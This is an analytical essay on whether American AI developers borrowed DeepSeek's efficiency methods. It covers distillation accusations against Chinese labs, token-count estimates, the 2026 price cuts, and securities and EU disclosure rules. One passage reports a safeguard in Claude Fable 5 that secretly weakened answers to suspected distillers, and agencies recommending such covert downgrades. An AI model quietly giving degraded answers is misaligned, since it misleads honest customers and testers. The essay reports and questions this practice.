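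The evidence is second-hand and covers a narrow part of OpenAI's business. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users*, The Information's source was a person familiar with discussions in which engineers told colleagues about the saving. OpenAI had used the new methods to serve people without a ChatGPT account, and then needed only a few hundred Nvidia chips for them. The Decoder adds that it was unclear how many chips OpenAI had needed before, which techniques it had used, or whether the saving would extend to the full product.

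Some later accounts link the saving to KV caches, but that link seems to come from commentators. WEKA's *OpenAI cut inference costs in half* sets out to explain "what's actually underneath it" and turns to an article about the race to expand KV caches. WEKA sells data storage for AI systems, so it benefits if customers believe that caching is the key to cheap inference. Its post interprets The Information's report and does not add a second source from inside OpenAI.

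This saving has more obvious explanations than cache compression, which helps most with long documents and agents. Guests have access to only a few features and probably hold mostly short conversations. A smaller model, larger batches or faster chip code could have saved more. OpenAI could also have reused one stored cache for the instructions that begin every guest conversation, a method that long predates DeepSeek's recent papers. The report shows that a closed developer can make a large efficiency gain without telling the public how, but gives no reason to think this gain came from a rival.

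### What would settle the question

Outsiders could look for signs of a new cache design by timing the models. With ordinary attention, each new token takes more computation as the text gets longer. In V4.1-Flash, lengthening the text from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation for each new token by only a quarter. A tester could send Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 texts of several lengths, repeat the test at different times of day, and compare how much each model slows down as the text gets longer. If only the newer model kept its speed, it would probably have some form of sparse or compressed attention. Batching, server load and speculative decoding also affect speed, so the result would be suggestive at best, and it would not show where the design came from.

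A description of the architecture would be much more informative, especially if it included small choices that engineers could have made in many ways. Two teams might independently decide to share entries between layers, but they would be much less likely to independently choose DeepSeek's three modes, the same grouping of layers and the same 4-bit format with one scaling factor for every 16 numbers. If a later American model matched V4.1-Flash in these details, that would be strong evidence of copying. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol would have to be compared with V4 or earlier designs.

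Dated internal records could show when Anthropic or OpenAI settled on each model's cache design, which alternatives its engineers tested, and whether any test plan named a DeepSeek paper. If the design was complete before DeepSeek published V4 in the spring of 2026, the company could not have taken it from that paper, though it might still have used MLA. If the records showed that the company tested V4's compressed attention in June and decided to adopt it in July, the blogger would be right about silent borrowing, even though the design did not come from the latest DeepSeek model.

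Cost records would show whether the companies had become more efficient or had accepted lower margins. The comparison would need the cost of serving a million cached tokens before and after the September releases, on the same chips and at the same level of use. Only the design records could show whose method had produced any saving.

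## Is a rival's low cost explained by copying?

American developers have also accused their cheaper rivals of copying, mostly through distillation (training one model on another's outputs) rather than through the use of published designs. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described such attempts in February 2026, and US government agencies later argued that distillation helps explain how Chinese companies build models so cheaply. But a company could train on Claude's answers and still owe most of its savings to its own engineering.

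### The accusations of February 2026

On 12 February OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after R1's release. Seetharaman and Arámburo (2026) reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models*, that OpenAI believed DeepSeek was also targeting other leading American companies.

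Google gave a more general account the same day. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed intended to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the campaign in real time. It attributed such attempts to researchers and private companies around the world but named none. In April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, nevertheless cited the report in testimony to Congress as an example of Google accusing Chinese companies.

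Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts that the company called fraudulent. Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said MiniMax and Moonshot had concentrated on coding and using software tools, while DeepSeek had sought step-by-step reasoning, grades for answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions.

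Anthropic expressed high confidence in these attributions, based on technical records and, in some cases, on what other companies had seen. The evidence against MiniMax seems strongest. Anthropic watched that campaign while it ran, matched its timing to MiniMax's public product plans, and saw nearly half the traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. But the average account made about 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could also make, so the case depends on patterns across accounts, which outsiders cannot examine because Anthropic did not publish the logs.

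### The joint response

In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about suspected distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Sharing should help them notice a campaign spread across several providers. But it doesn't make the evidence easier for outsiders to check, and all three compete with the companies under suspicion.

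The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, took up the complaint on 23 April in a memo to federal agencies. He accused mostly China-based groups of "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that he also warned of products that appear comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. On that view, rivals look efficient partly because the tests overstate how good their models are.

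Anthropic made further accusations over the summer, telling two senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts to make 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reported. When Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model in July, American officials accused the company of stealing from Anthropic. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese firms that distil covertly on an industrial scale, in a post that TechRadar quotes. The same month, OpenAI joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in signing an open letter that warned against premature restrictions on open-weight models.

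On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling frontier AI models. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 "misleading" because it left out the true cost of data acquired through distillation, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies wrote that the companies ran these campaigns "likely with Chinese government awareness", but gave no direct evidence that the government had directed them.

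### Replies and objections

China's government rejected the advisory. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026). The commerce ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound". Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that by 18 September China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment, though Moonshot had denied the accusation about K3 in July.

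DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in 2025, during *Nature*'s peer review of the R1 paper and before any of these documents appeared. Its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, and that V3's base model had learned from ordinary web pages and e-books. They also acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 could have learned from those models indirectly.

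Mahmood presented the R1 paper as support for the accusation because it describes how external data improved the model. But external data need not come from a rival's model, and R1-Zero, which accounted for more than two-thirds of the $294,000 DeepSeek reported, learned without worked examples. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, told *Nature* that he could not be certain DeepSeek had avoided OpenAI's outputs. But other labs had since reproduced enough of the method to suggest that it worked without those outputs.

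Some researchers also doubted the charge against Moonshot, citing a lack of evidence and K3's technical innovations (Shen 2026: *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash report gives some support on the second point, since it cites K3 as evidence for a way of applying the Muon optimizer. Moonshot could not have learned which optimizer Anthropic uses from Claude's answers to coding questions.

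Another objection is that American developers also train on work they did not create. In its March 2025 proposals to the White House for a national AI plan, OpenAI asked the government to preserve American models' ability to learn from copyrighted material, as Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* also describes. The privacy group EPIC takes concerns about Chinese theft seriously, but points out that everyone involved has reasons to portray DeepSeek's progress as a violation of norms, whether or not it was one.

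Distilling a rival's model differs from collecting news articles on the open web. Anthropic bars competitors from training on Claude and does not sell access to it in China, whereas a newspaper has usually made no agreement with the developer that collects its articles. Even if distillation breaks a contract, the legal research institute LawAI concludes that American trade secret law does not seem to cover mass distillation, since the distiller receives the kind of output that any legitimate customer could get. LawAI thinks the case would be different if distillers had obtained full reasoning that the provider keeps private.

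### What distillation can make cheaper

Distillation mainly saves on data for the later stages of training. A developer that wants its model to fix software bugs needs realistic tasks, good solutions and a way to grade new attempts. It can pay programmers to produce all three or get them from a stronger model. Interconnected, a blog on technology in the United States and China, describes a Chinese team that gave up on local data vendors because the quality was too poor. A lab in that position gains more from Claude's answers than an American lab with good suppliers would.

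Savings from a smaller KV cache or from using fewer parameters for each token depend on the model's design, while savings from 8-bit arithmetic and better scheduling depend on how engineers run the training. A rival therefore cannot get these savings by distilling a model that has them, because distillation only trains on that model's answers. The rival has to find the methods in a paper or work them out.

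Distillation could indirectly reduce the cost of serving a given level of quality, even though it doesn't make a model of a given size cheaper to run. Good training data can bring a small model close to the quality of a larger one that costs more to run, as with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs.

Reinforcement learning further limits the savings from distillation. In the newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains that a model has to generate its own attempts during this stage, which takes most of the computation. Another model can still set the tasks or grade the results. Distillation therefore helps less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

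### What the exchange counts amount to

Lambert estimated that an exchange might contain 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. At that length, the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax and Moonshot in February would total roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. Lambert's team used 20 billion tokens of worked examples for Olmo 3, an open American model, and he thought ten times as much would be reasonable. MiniMax and Moonshot could therefore have used the exchanges to improve their models noticeably.

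That estimate may be too high. An agent rereads its whole history at every step, so a long exchange may contain few new tokens. The agencies wrote of billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which suggests closer to 1,000 tokens per exchange, though they may not have meant the phrase as a measurement. The table applies both estimates to Anthropic's February figures and to the later figures in its September threat report, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) summarises.

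| Developer and period | Exchanges | Tokens at 1,000 per exchange | Tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported in February 2026 | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot, reported in February 2026 | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax, reported in February 2026 | 13 million | 13 billion | 130 to 325 billion |
| Z.ai, 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34 to 85 billion |
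| DeepSeek, 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 12 billion | 121 to 303 billion |
| Moonshot, May to July 2026 | 23 million | 23 billion | 230 to 575 billion |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 151 billion | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |

Even the lower figures are upper limits on what was used in training. Developers discard many examples, and Anthropic says the traffic it saw included requests from unrelated customers. Lambert adds that answers from a particular teacher model sometimes make the student model worse. Alibaba's total is more than five times what Anthropic had reported for April to June, so either the traffic surged in July or Anthropic later attributed many more accounts to the company.

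The figures for DeepSeek changed the most. Lambert judged in February that 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, which seems right. But Anthropic then counted 80 times as many in two weeks of July. Even at 1,000 tokens each, that is enough to matter for later stages of training, so Lambert's judgement doesn't cover the models DeepSeek has trained since.

At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, MiniMax's 325 billion tokens would have cost $4.9 million, about 3 percent of what it spent on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025. Generating that many tokens with a model of V3's design would take less than 1 percent of the computation used to train V3. MiniMax would therefore have saved little by not generating the text itself, but it could have gained better text than its own model could write.

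### Does distillation explain DeepSeek's $5.6 million?

Pretraining accounts for almost all of the chip time in DeepSeek's cost figure for V3. The final stages, where distilled answers would help most, cost only about $10,000. The agencies are right that the total leaves out the cost of data, but SecureWorld notes that they offered no independent estimate.

Adding the purchase price of distilled data would probably change the figure very little. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would have cost at most $56,000 at $15 per million tokens. DeepSeek would have had to buy about 370 billion tokens at that price to double the cost of V3. The agencies may instead have meant what American companies spent developing the models that produced the answers. That sum would be much larger, but by the same reasoning the cost of every model should include what publishers spent on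 the books and articles it learned from.

Distillation could still have made V3 better than its training budget alone would allow. If it gave V3 the quality of a model that needed twice the compute, the equivalent cost would be about $11 million, still below the tens of millions that Amodei gave for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the effect were fourfold, the cost would be $22 million, which is within that range. Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving is consistent with either, so these figures alone don't rule out a large contribution from distillation.

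The release dates make a contribution of that size harder to support. According to SecureWorld, the agencies say that DeepSeek's campaign helped train V3 and R1, and they list Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among its targets. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, after both V3 and R1, and the others came out later still, so none of them can have helped train the original versions. The only listed models old enough are some variants of GPT-4. The agencies may have meant the updated versions that DeepSeek sold under both names during 2025, but those were not the models that alarmed investors in January.

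Distillation therefore looks like a minor cause of V3's low reported cost. It may also have improved V3's quality, but that effect is unmeasured. It may have contributed more to the models that Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba released in 2026, because the exchange counts are much larger. To tell how much more, outsiders would need to know which answers those companies kept and how well the same model performs when trained without those answers.

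### Accurate accusations and overlooked innovations

Anthropic used its February statement to argue for export controls. It wrote that Chinese labs' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models" and that observers had mistaken these advances for proof that innovation could get around the controls. The statement doesn't mention DeepSeek's work on KV caches and mixtures of experts. Thirteen months earlier, Amodei had called that work genuine innovation and had explained V3's cost without taking a position on distillation.

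Anthropic also listed DeepSeek first, although DeepSeek accounted for about 1 percent of the exchanges and MiniMax for nearly 80 percent. Lambert attributes this to DeepSeek being the Chinese developer Americans know best. A reader could easily have concluded that distillation explained DeepSeek's efficiency, even though Anthropic's numbers gave little support for this.

The law and policy forum Just Security concluded more cautiously that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", which allows for engineering as a partial cause. Bessent gave engineering less credit in September, saying that Chinese developers "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". Lambert disagrees with that kind of argument, and notes that Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, even though Sonnet had learned partly from Opus.

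The accusations also cover only Chinese developers' borrowing from American companies. One reader of Lambert's essay commented that Anthropic can improve its products with the methods that Chinese developers publish. American companies can count suspicious requests to their own models, but DeepSeek has no comparable way to count the rivals that have used its cache designs.

### Hiding the reasoning

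Fear of distillation has given closed developers a reason to disclose less to their customers. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and that text is valuable training data because another model can learn the method from it as well as the result. Google used to show users the full text of Gemini's reasoning but now usually shows a summary, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation is the likely reason. Some early academic research on reasoning models had relied on the full text.

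Developers can also make their models' answers less useful to distillers. Google says it has defences that can degrade the performance of a student model. Anthropic built a safeguard into Claude Fable 5 that could alter or weaken answers to suspected distillers without telling them. After complaints, it apologised in June 2026 for making "the wrong trade-off", according to WinBuzzer (2026), and said that flagged requests would visibly go to an older model instead. Three months later, the US agencies recommended an approach much like Anthropic's original one. They advised companies to give suspected distillers worse answers in secret, but to tell legitimate researchers about any change.

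The agencies reasoned that a distiller who learns of the downgrade can work around it. But if the downgrade is secret, an honest customer who triggers the same filter will take the worse answers as a sign of a worse model. Secret downgrades could also distort outside comparisons of efficiency, because a tester who sends thousands of similar questions may be mistaken for a distiller.

Anthropic later changed how its API handles reasoning from earlier in a conversation. Its help page presents the change as a way to make distillation harder, and warns that software that rewrites earlier parts of a conversation may need adjusting. In October, according to EconoTimes, the company reported that its safeguards cut the data distillers obtained by 90 to 99 percent and blocked harmless requests in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases. It also said that distillers were now extracting 10 to 100 times fewer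 reasoning tokens. This implies that they had been getting some before, so the legal position may be less clear than LawAI thought when it had seen no evidence of distillers obtaining full private reasoning.

If Anthropic's October figures are right, they allow a rough test of the causal claim. The next models from developers that depended on Claude's answers should improve more slowly at coding and tool use, unless those developers can use data they have already collected or get similar answers from another company's model. Their caches and cost per token should be unaffected.

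## What do companies tell investors and customers when a rival becomes cheaper?

*Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 16.86 percent on 27 January 2025, and that the resulting $589 billion loss in market value was the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Nvidia makes most of the chips that developers use for AI, and investors feared that developers would buy fewer of them if DeepSeek could build a good model so cheaply. Kahn doubted that evening, in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (2025), that DeepSeek was as dangerous to Nvidia as many assumed. The shares rose almost 9 percent the next day.

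An Nvidia spokesperson told Quartz that DeepSeek was "an excellent AI advancement" and a perfect example of test-time scaling, which means improving a model's answers by letting it compute for longer. The company added that inference requires large numbers of Nvidia chips. It presented DeepSeek's efficiency as a reason to expect more orders and did not dispute it.

### The next earnings calls

Meta and Microsoft both held their quarterly earnings calls two days after the sell-off. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said DeepSeek had done several novel things that Meta was still digesting, and had made advances "that we will hope to implement in our systems". He expected the rest of the field to learn something from every new competitor. He thought it was too early to tell what DeepSeek meant for spending on data centres, but still considered heavy spending an advantage.

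Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, credited DeepSeek with "some real innovations" and compared some of them to what OpenAI had found with o1. He told investors that customers would benefit as such methods spread. The same day, Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, began offering DeepSeek's R1 on its cloud, so it could earn money from either company's models.

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, praised DeepSeek's team on the company's 4 February earnings call but said that Google's Gemini Flash models were among the most efficient available, even compared with DeepSeek's V3 and R1. He did not say that Google would adopt any of DeepSeek's methods. Alphabet also said it planned to invest about $75 billion in 2025, mostly in servers and data centres.

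After Nvidia reported its results on 26 February, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, again praised DeepSeek and called demand for the company's newest chips "extraordinary" (McKenna, 2025, *Jensen Huang hails DeepSeek, touts ‘extraordinary’ Blackwell demand after Nvidia crushes earnings*).

Of these executives, only Zuckerberg said his company hoped to use a rival's advances. He did not name a method, and he was talking about the future, so his remark is not evidence that Meta had adopted anything.

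### Why Zuckerberg was plainer with investors

Meta's next major product announcement gave DeepSeek less credit. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, its first family of mixture-of-experts models. In the launch post, Meta compared one of the models with DeepSeek-V3 on benchmarks and noted that it used fewer than half as many active parameters, but did not credit DeepSeek for any part of the design. Google and others had published mixture-of-experts models years earlier, so Meta did not necessarily get the idea from DeepSeek. But the post did not mention that Meta's chief executive had hoped, ten weeks earlier, to use DeepSeek's advances.

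Meta had just told investors that it would spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, and they wanted to know whether a cheaper method had made that plan wasteful. Zuckerberg could reassure them by saying that Meta would benefit from the method too. Customers, by contrast, care about a model's price and quality and have little reason to ask who invented its router.

Companies also find it harder to avoid a subject on an earnings call than in a launch post. Marketing staff choose what a post covers, but analysts ask their own questions, and after a record market loss they were certain to ask about DeepSeek. Avoiding the subject would have worried them. Answering carried little legal risk, because American law gives companies some protection for forward-looking statements, such as saying they hope to adopt something, if they include suitable warnings.

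Meta also had less to lose than a closed developer, because it earned its money from advertising and gave away Llama's weights. DeepSeek's low prices did not threaten its main business. OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to their models, and as private companies they held no public earnings calls. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference between Zuckerberg's answer and their leaders' comments came from his speaking on an earnings call and how much from Meta's different business model.

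### Does cheaper AI increase total spending?

As the sell-off began, Nadella posted that the "Jevons paradox" had struck again. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Nadella likewise expected people to use far more AI as models became cheaper to run.

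Total spending rises only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. Economists often describe demand by its elasticity, ε. If the price falls by a factor of f and elasticity is constant, use grows by a factor of f^ε and spending changes by a factor of:

f^(ε − 1)

If the price of processing text falls fivefold and the elasticity of demand is 1.3, customers process 8.1 times as much text and spend 62 percent more. With an elasticity of 0.7, they process 3.1 times as much and spend 38 percent less. Use more than triples in both cases, so growing use alone does not confirm the paradox.

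The same reasoning applies to chips, with computation per answer in place of price. If a new method needs a fifth of the computation, developers need more chips only if demand grows more than fivefold. But if a developer cuts its price by accepting a lower profit margin, computation per answer stays the same, so any increase in use requires more chips. A price war can therefore increase Nvidia's sales even if it reduces its customers' profits.

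Spending did not fall afterward. Alphabet invested about $91 billion in 2025, well above its plan. The compute commitments in Anthropic's prospectus total more than $530 billion over eight to ten years, according to *Anthropic Files a 338-Page S-1 Prospectus* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total at roughly $800 billion.

These sums show that investors were wrong if they expected DeepSeek to cause an early collapse in demand for chips, but cheaper AI may not have caused the increase. Developers also wanted to train larger models, customers found uses for abilities that older models lacked, and no company wanted to fall behind. Spending might have grown even faster without DeepSeek's methods. The commitments also reflect companies' sales forecasts, which may be wrong.

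Prices and revenue from 2026 come closer to a test. Chen (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley's Star Siblings Are Still Telling the Most Expensive Story*, a Chinese-language article for Tencent News, that the average price businesses actually paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68. At the lower price, businesses would have had to use 1.7 times as many tokens to spend the same amount. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent between the second and third quarters, to $16.8 billion, so higher sales volume more than made up for any fall in its own prices. But some of that growth may have come from customers who would otherwise have paid another developer.

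Greater use doesn't always bring in more money. In August, Chinese models made up eight of the ten that processed the most text on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. But Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories, according to *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026).

OpenAI has better data than any of these outsiders. It should be able to tell from its records whether customers' use of GPT-5.6 Luna more than quintupled after the 80 percent price cut in July 2026. It would also have to subtract the work customers moved from its more expensive models.

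### The price cuts of 2026

Customers were already complaining about their bills before the cuts began. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were becoming aware of how much they spent on Claude (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). Matt Rogers, who runs the appliance company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

In mid-July Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on several tests. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) called it the latest model "to rock financial markets" but gave no share-price figures. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW that Chinese developers were building comparable models for a tenth of the cost and charging a tenth of the American price. He also predicted that a bubble in American AI would deflate within a year.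 US government threats of sanctions and bans on Chinese models could also have caused any fall in share prices that week.

When OpenAI cut Luna's price on 30 July, it also cut the price of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 percent. It attributed both cuts to its own efficiency work, some of it done by GPT-5.6 Sol. The only competing model it mentioned was Fable 5, an expensive American model. OpenAI wrote that Luna beat Fable 5 on a test of professional work and cost nearly 99 percent less per task. It did not mention the Chinese models, which might have made Luna look less cheap.

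The timing suggests that competition also mattered. Axios pointed out that such cuts often come months after a launch, whereas OpenAI made this one after three weeks. K3 had appeared in the meantime, and on 24 July Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5, advertising frontier intelligence "at half the price" of Fable 5 (Ars Technica, *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground*, 2026). If years of engineering had made Luna so cheap, OpenAI could presumably have offered most of the price cut at launch, although the savings that Sol found may have come later.

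Anthropic gave no reason for its decision on 10 August to keep Sonnet 5 at its introductory price. It did not reply when a reporter asked for comment, according to The Stack's *Anthropic follows OpenAI with frontier model price cuts*.

The increase that Anthropic dropped, from $2 to $3 per million input tokens, would have been larger than it appeared. Willison notes that Sonnet 5 splits the same text into about 30 percent more tokens than Sonnet 4.6, the model it replaced. Text that cost $3 to process with Sonnet 4.6 therefore costs about $2.60 with Sonnet 5, or 13 percent less, and would have cost about $3.90 after the increase.

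On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other. Anthropic said Claude Opus 5.5 cost around 40 percent less to run than Opus 5, which is plausible for agents that reread a lot of stored text. *What AI slowdown?* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) quotes both companies as saying they were passing savings on to customers.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reason the company gave | Competitor mentioned in the explanation |
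|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts Luna by 80% and Terra by 20% | Its own efficiency improvements | Anthropic, in a benchmark comparison |
| 10 August | Anthropic keeps Sonnet 5 at its introductory price | None | None |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Opus 5.5 at 20% less than Opus 5 for ordinary input | Efficiency savings | None |
| 22 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol at half GPT-5.6 Sol's promotional price | Better caching and inference | None |

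Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at the payments company Ramp, gave Forlini and Nolan a different explanation. He said OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war that was making it harder for them to profit from AI. Developers seem to have been willing to switch. Chen writes that in the week of 7 September, developers using OpenRouter spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in two and a half years. On 18 September Kimi K3 became available on Amazon's cloud, where many large companies buy Claude.

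Both explanations can be true, because efficiency determines how far a company can cut its price without losing money, while competition affects how much of the saving customers get. But a company seeking investors has a reason to mention only efficiency, because saying that it had to match a rival would suggest that its profits are at risk. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 10 percent in the first half of 2026 and 11 percent in the third quarter, so the summer's price changes had not visibly hurt it. The September cuts came too late to have much effect on the third-quarter figure.

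### What American securities law requires

None of the main American disclosure rules requires a company to say whose technical method it uses. A prospectus, the document in which a company offers shares to the public, must describe risk factors, the important things that could make the investment lose value. A company threatened by cheaper competitors should therefore warn investors about them, but it doesn't have to explain how they became cheaper or whether it has copied them.

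A separate rule, Rule 10b-5, bars companies from making false statements about material facts and from leaving out facts that investors need to avoid being misled by what the company did say. It also applies to private companies' shares. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding what to do.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that pure silence does not violate this part of the rule. Macquarie owned a business that stored fuel, including a high-sulphur oil that new international shipping rules were about to restrict. Investors sued because Macquarie had not told them about the danger. The court held that they could sue under this part of the rule only if the omission had made something else Macquarie said misleading. It called such statements half-truths, and gave the example of a child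 who admits to having dessert but doesn't mention eating the whole cake.

Companies can still be liable for some omissions after the decision. Investors can also sue over a prospectus that leaves out a fact the disclosure rules specifically required, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, can act on its own. But these rules don't specifically require companies to credit rivals for technical work either.

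Suppose a listed developer uses one of DeepSeek's cache designs to cut its serving costs by 40 percent. It can tell investors about the saving without mentioning DeepSeek. If it also claims that its own researchers invented every method involved, that claim is false, and it may be unlawful if investors would care. They would be more likely to care if the developer might lose a licence it needed to use the design, or if the design infringed a patent. The law would then require the developer to disclose the risk to its business, but the disclosure would not have to credit the inventor.

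Companies also risk being sued if they describe something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed a case against Facebook to continue because the company had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data when some allegedly already had. The Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal in 2024 without deciding the question. By the same reasoning, a developer that has already lost major customers to a cheaper model could face a similar lawsuit if it warns only that it might lose them.

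Regulation FD, short for "fair disclosure", requires a listed company to publish material information that its executives share privately with investors. It could apply, for example, if an executive told a fund manager that a rival's method would halve the company's costs. It does not apply if the executive tells nobody.

### What the prospectuses add

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Anthropic warns that stricter Western regulation could let competitors elsewhere innovate and expand faster (Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*). It also acknowledges that many of its large customers are not tied to Claude by long-term contracts. Investors can learn from these warnings that a cheaper rival could take business from Anthropic, but not which of that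 rival's methods Anthropic might use in response.

Anthropic plans to stay ahead mainly by using its own models. Mowshowitz reads the company as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to do AI research. Anthropic also warns that Claude already writes much of its code and increasingly does its research, so the company could lose track of parts of its own operations. This could make attribution harder, because Claude may have learned DeepSeek's published methods during training. If it proposed a similar cache design, Anthropic's engineers might not know where the idea came from.

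The accounts in the prospectus show costs more clearly than methods. Huxiu calculates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure fell from 160 percent of revenue in 2025 to 48 percent in the first half of 2026. Cheaper inference could have contributed, but so could more sales to customers willing to pay high prices. Z.ai and MiniMax also disclosed their compute spending in their listing documents. Z.ai still credited DeepSeek a month after going public, but it did so in its GLM-5 technical report, which was written for researchers.

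Outsiders will have more filings to compare as more AI developers go public. SpaceX listed in June and raised $75 billion. A method that halves the computation needed for each answer would lower SpaceX's costs as a developer but could reduce demand for the data centres it leases to rivals. OpenAI has confidentially filed a draft registration statement and is now likely to list in 2027, according to *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026). It will have to publish the filing before marketing its shares. In July Moonshot was planning a listing in Hong Kong.

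Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November listing (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Now that the company has public shareholders, analysts will be able to ask Amodei what they asked Zuckerberg in January 2025.

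## What do disclosure laws make developers reveal about efficiency?

Securities law does not require a company to say whose technical method it uses. The European Union's AI law requires developers to document how they built a model and how much compute it took, but most of that documentation is for regulators rather than the public. California and New York require public reports, which need not cover design, compute or energy.

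### The European Union

Article 53 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation and give it to national authorities or the AI Office on request. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission fine providers from August 2026.

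Annex XI of the Act requires the documentation to include the model's architecture, number of parameters, training techniques, and key design choices with the reasons for them. The provider must also report the computational resources used for training, for example in FLOP, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A developer that used a compressed KV cache would have to describe it here if it was a key design choice.

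In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that includes a Model Documentation Form. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. The form has fields for training time, compute and energy, and for the compute a model needs to complete a benchmark inference task. With forms from two developers, officials could compare the resources needed to train and run two models of similar ability, which outsiders cannot do for closed models.

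Companies that build products on a model are entitled to know its architecture and number of parameters, but not its compute or energy use. The provider may withhold trade secrets from these companies but not from the AI Office, whose officials must keep what they learn confidential. The public gets only a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of openly licensed models are exempt from most of these documentation requirements if they publish the weights and describe the architecture. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models, which must also undergo safety evaluations. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

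### California and New York

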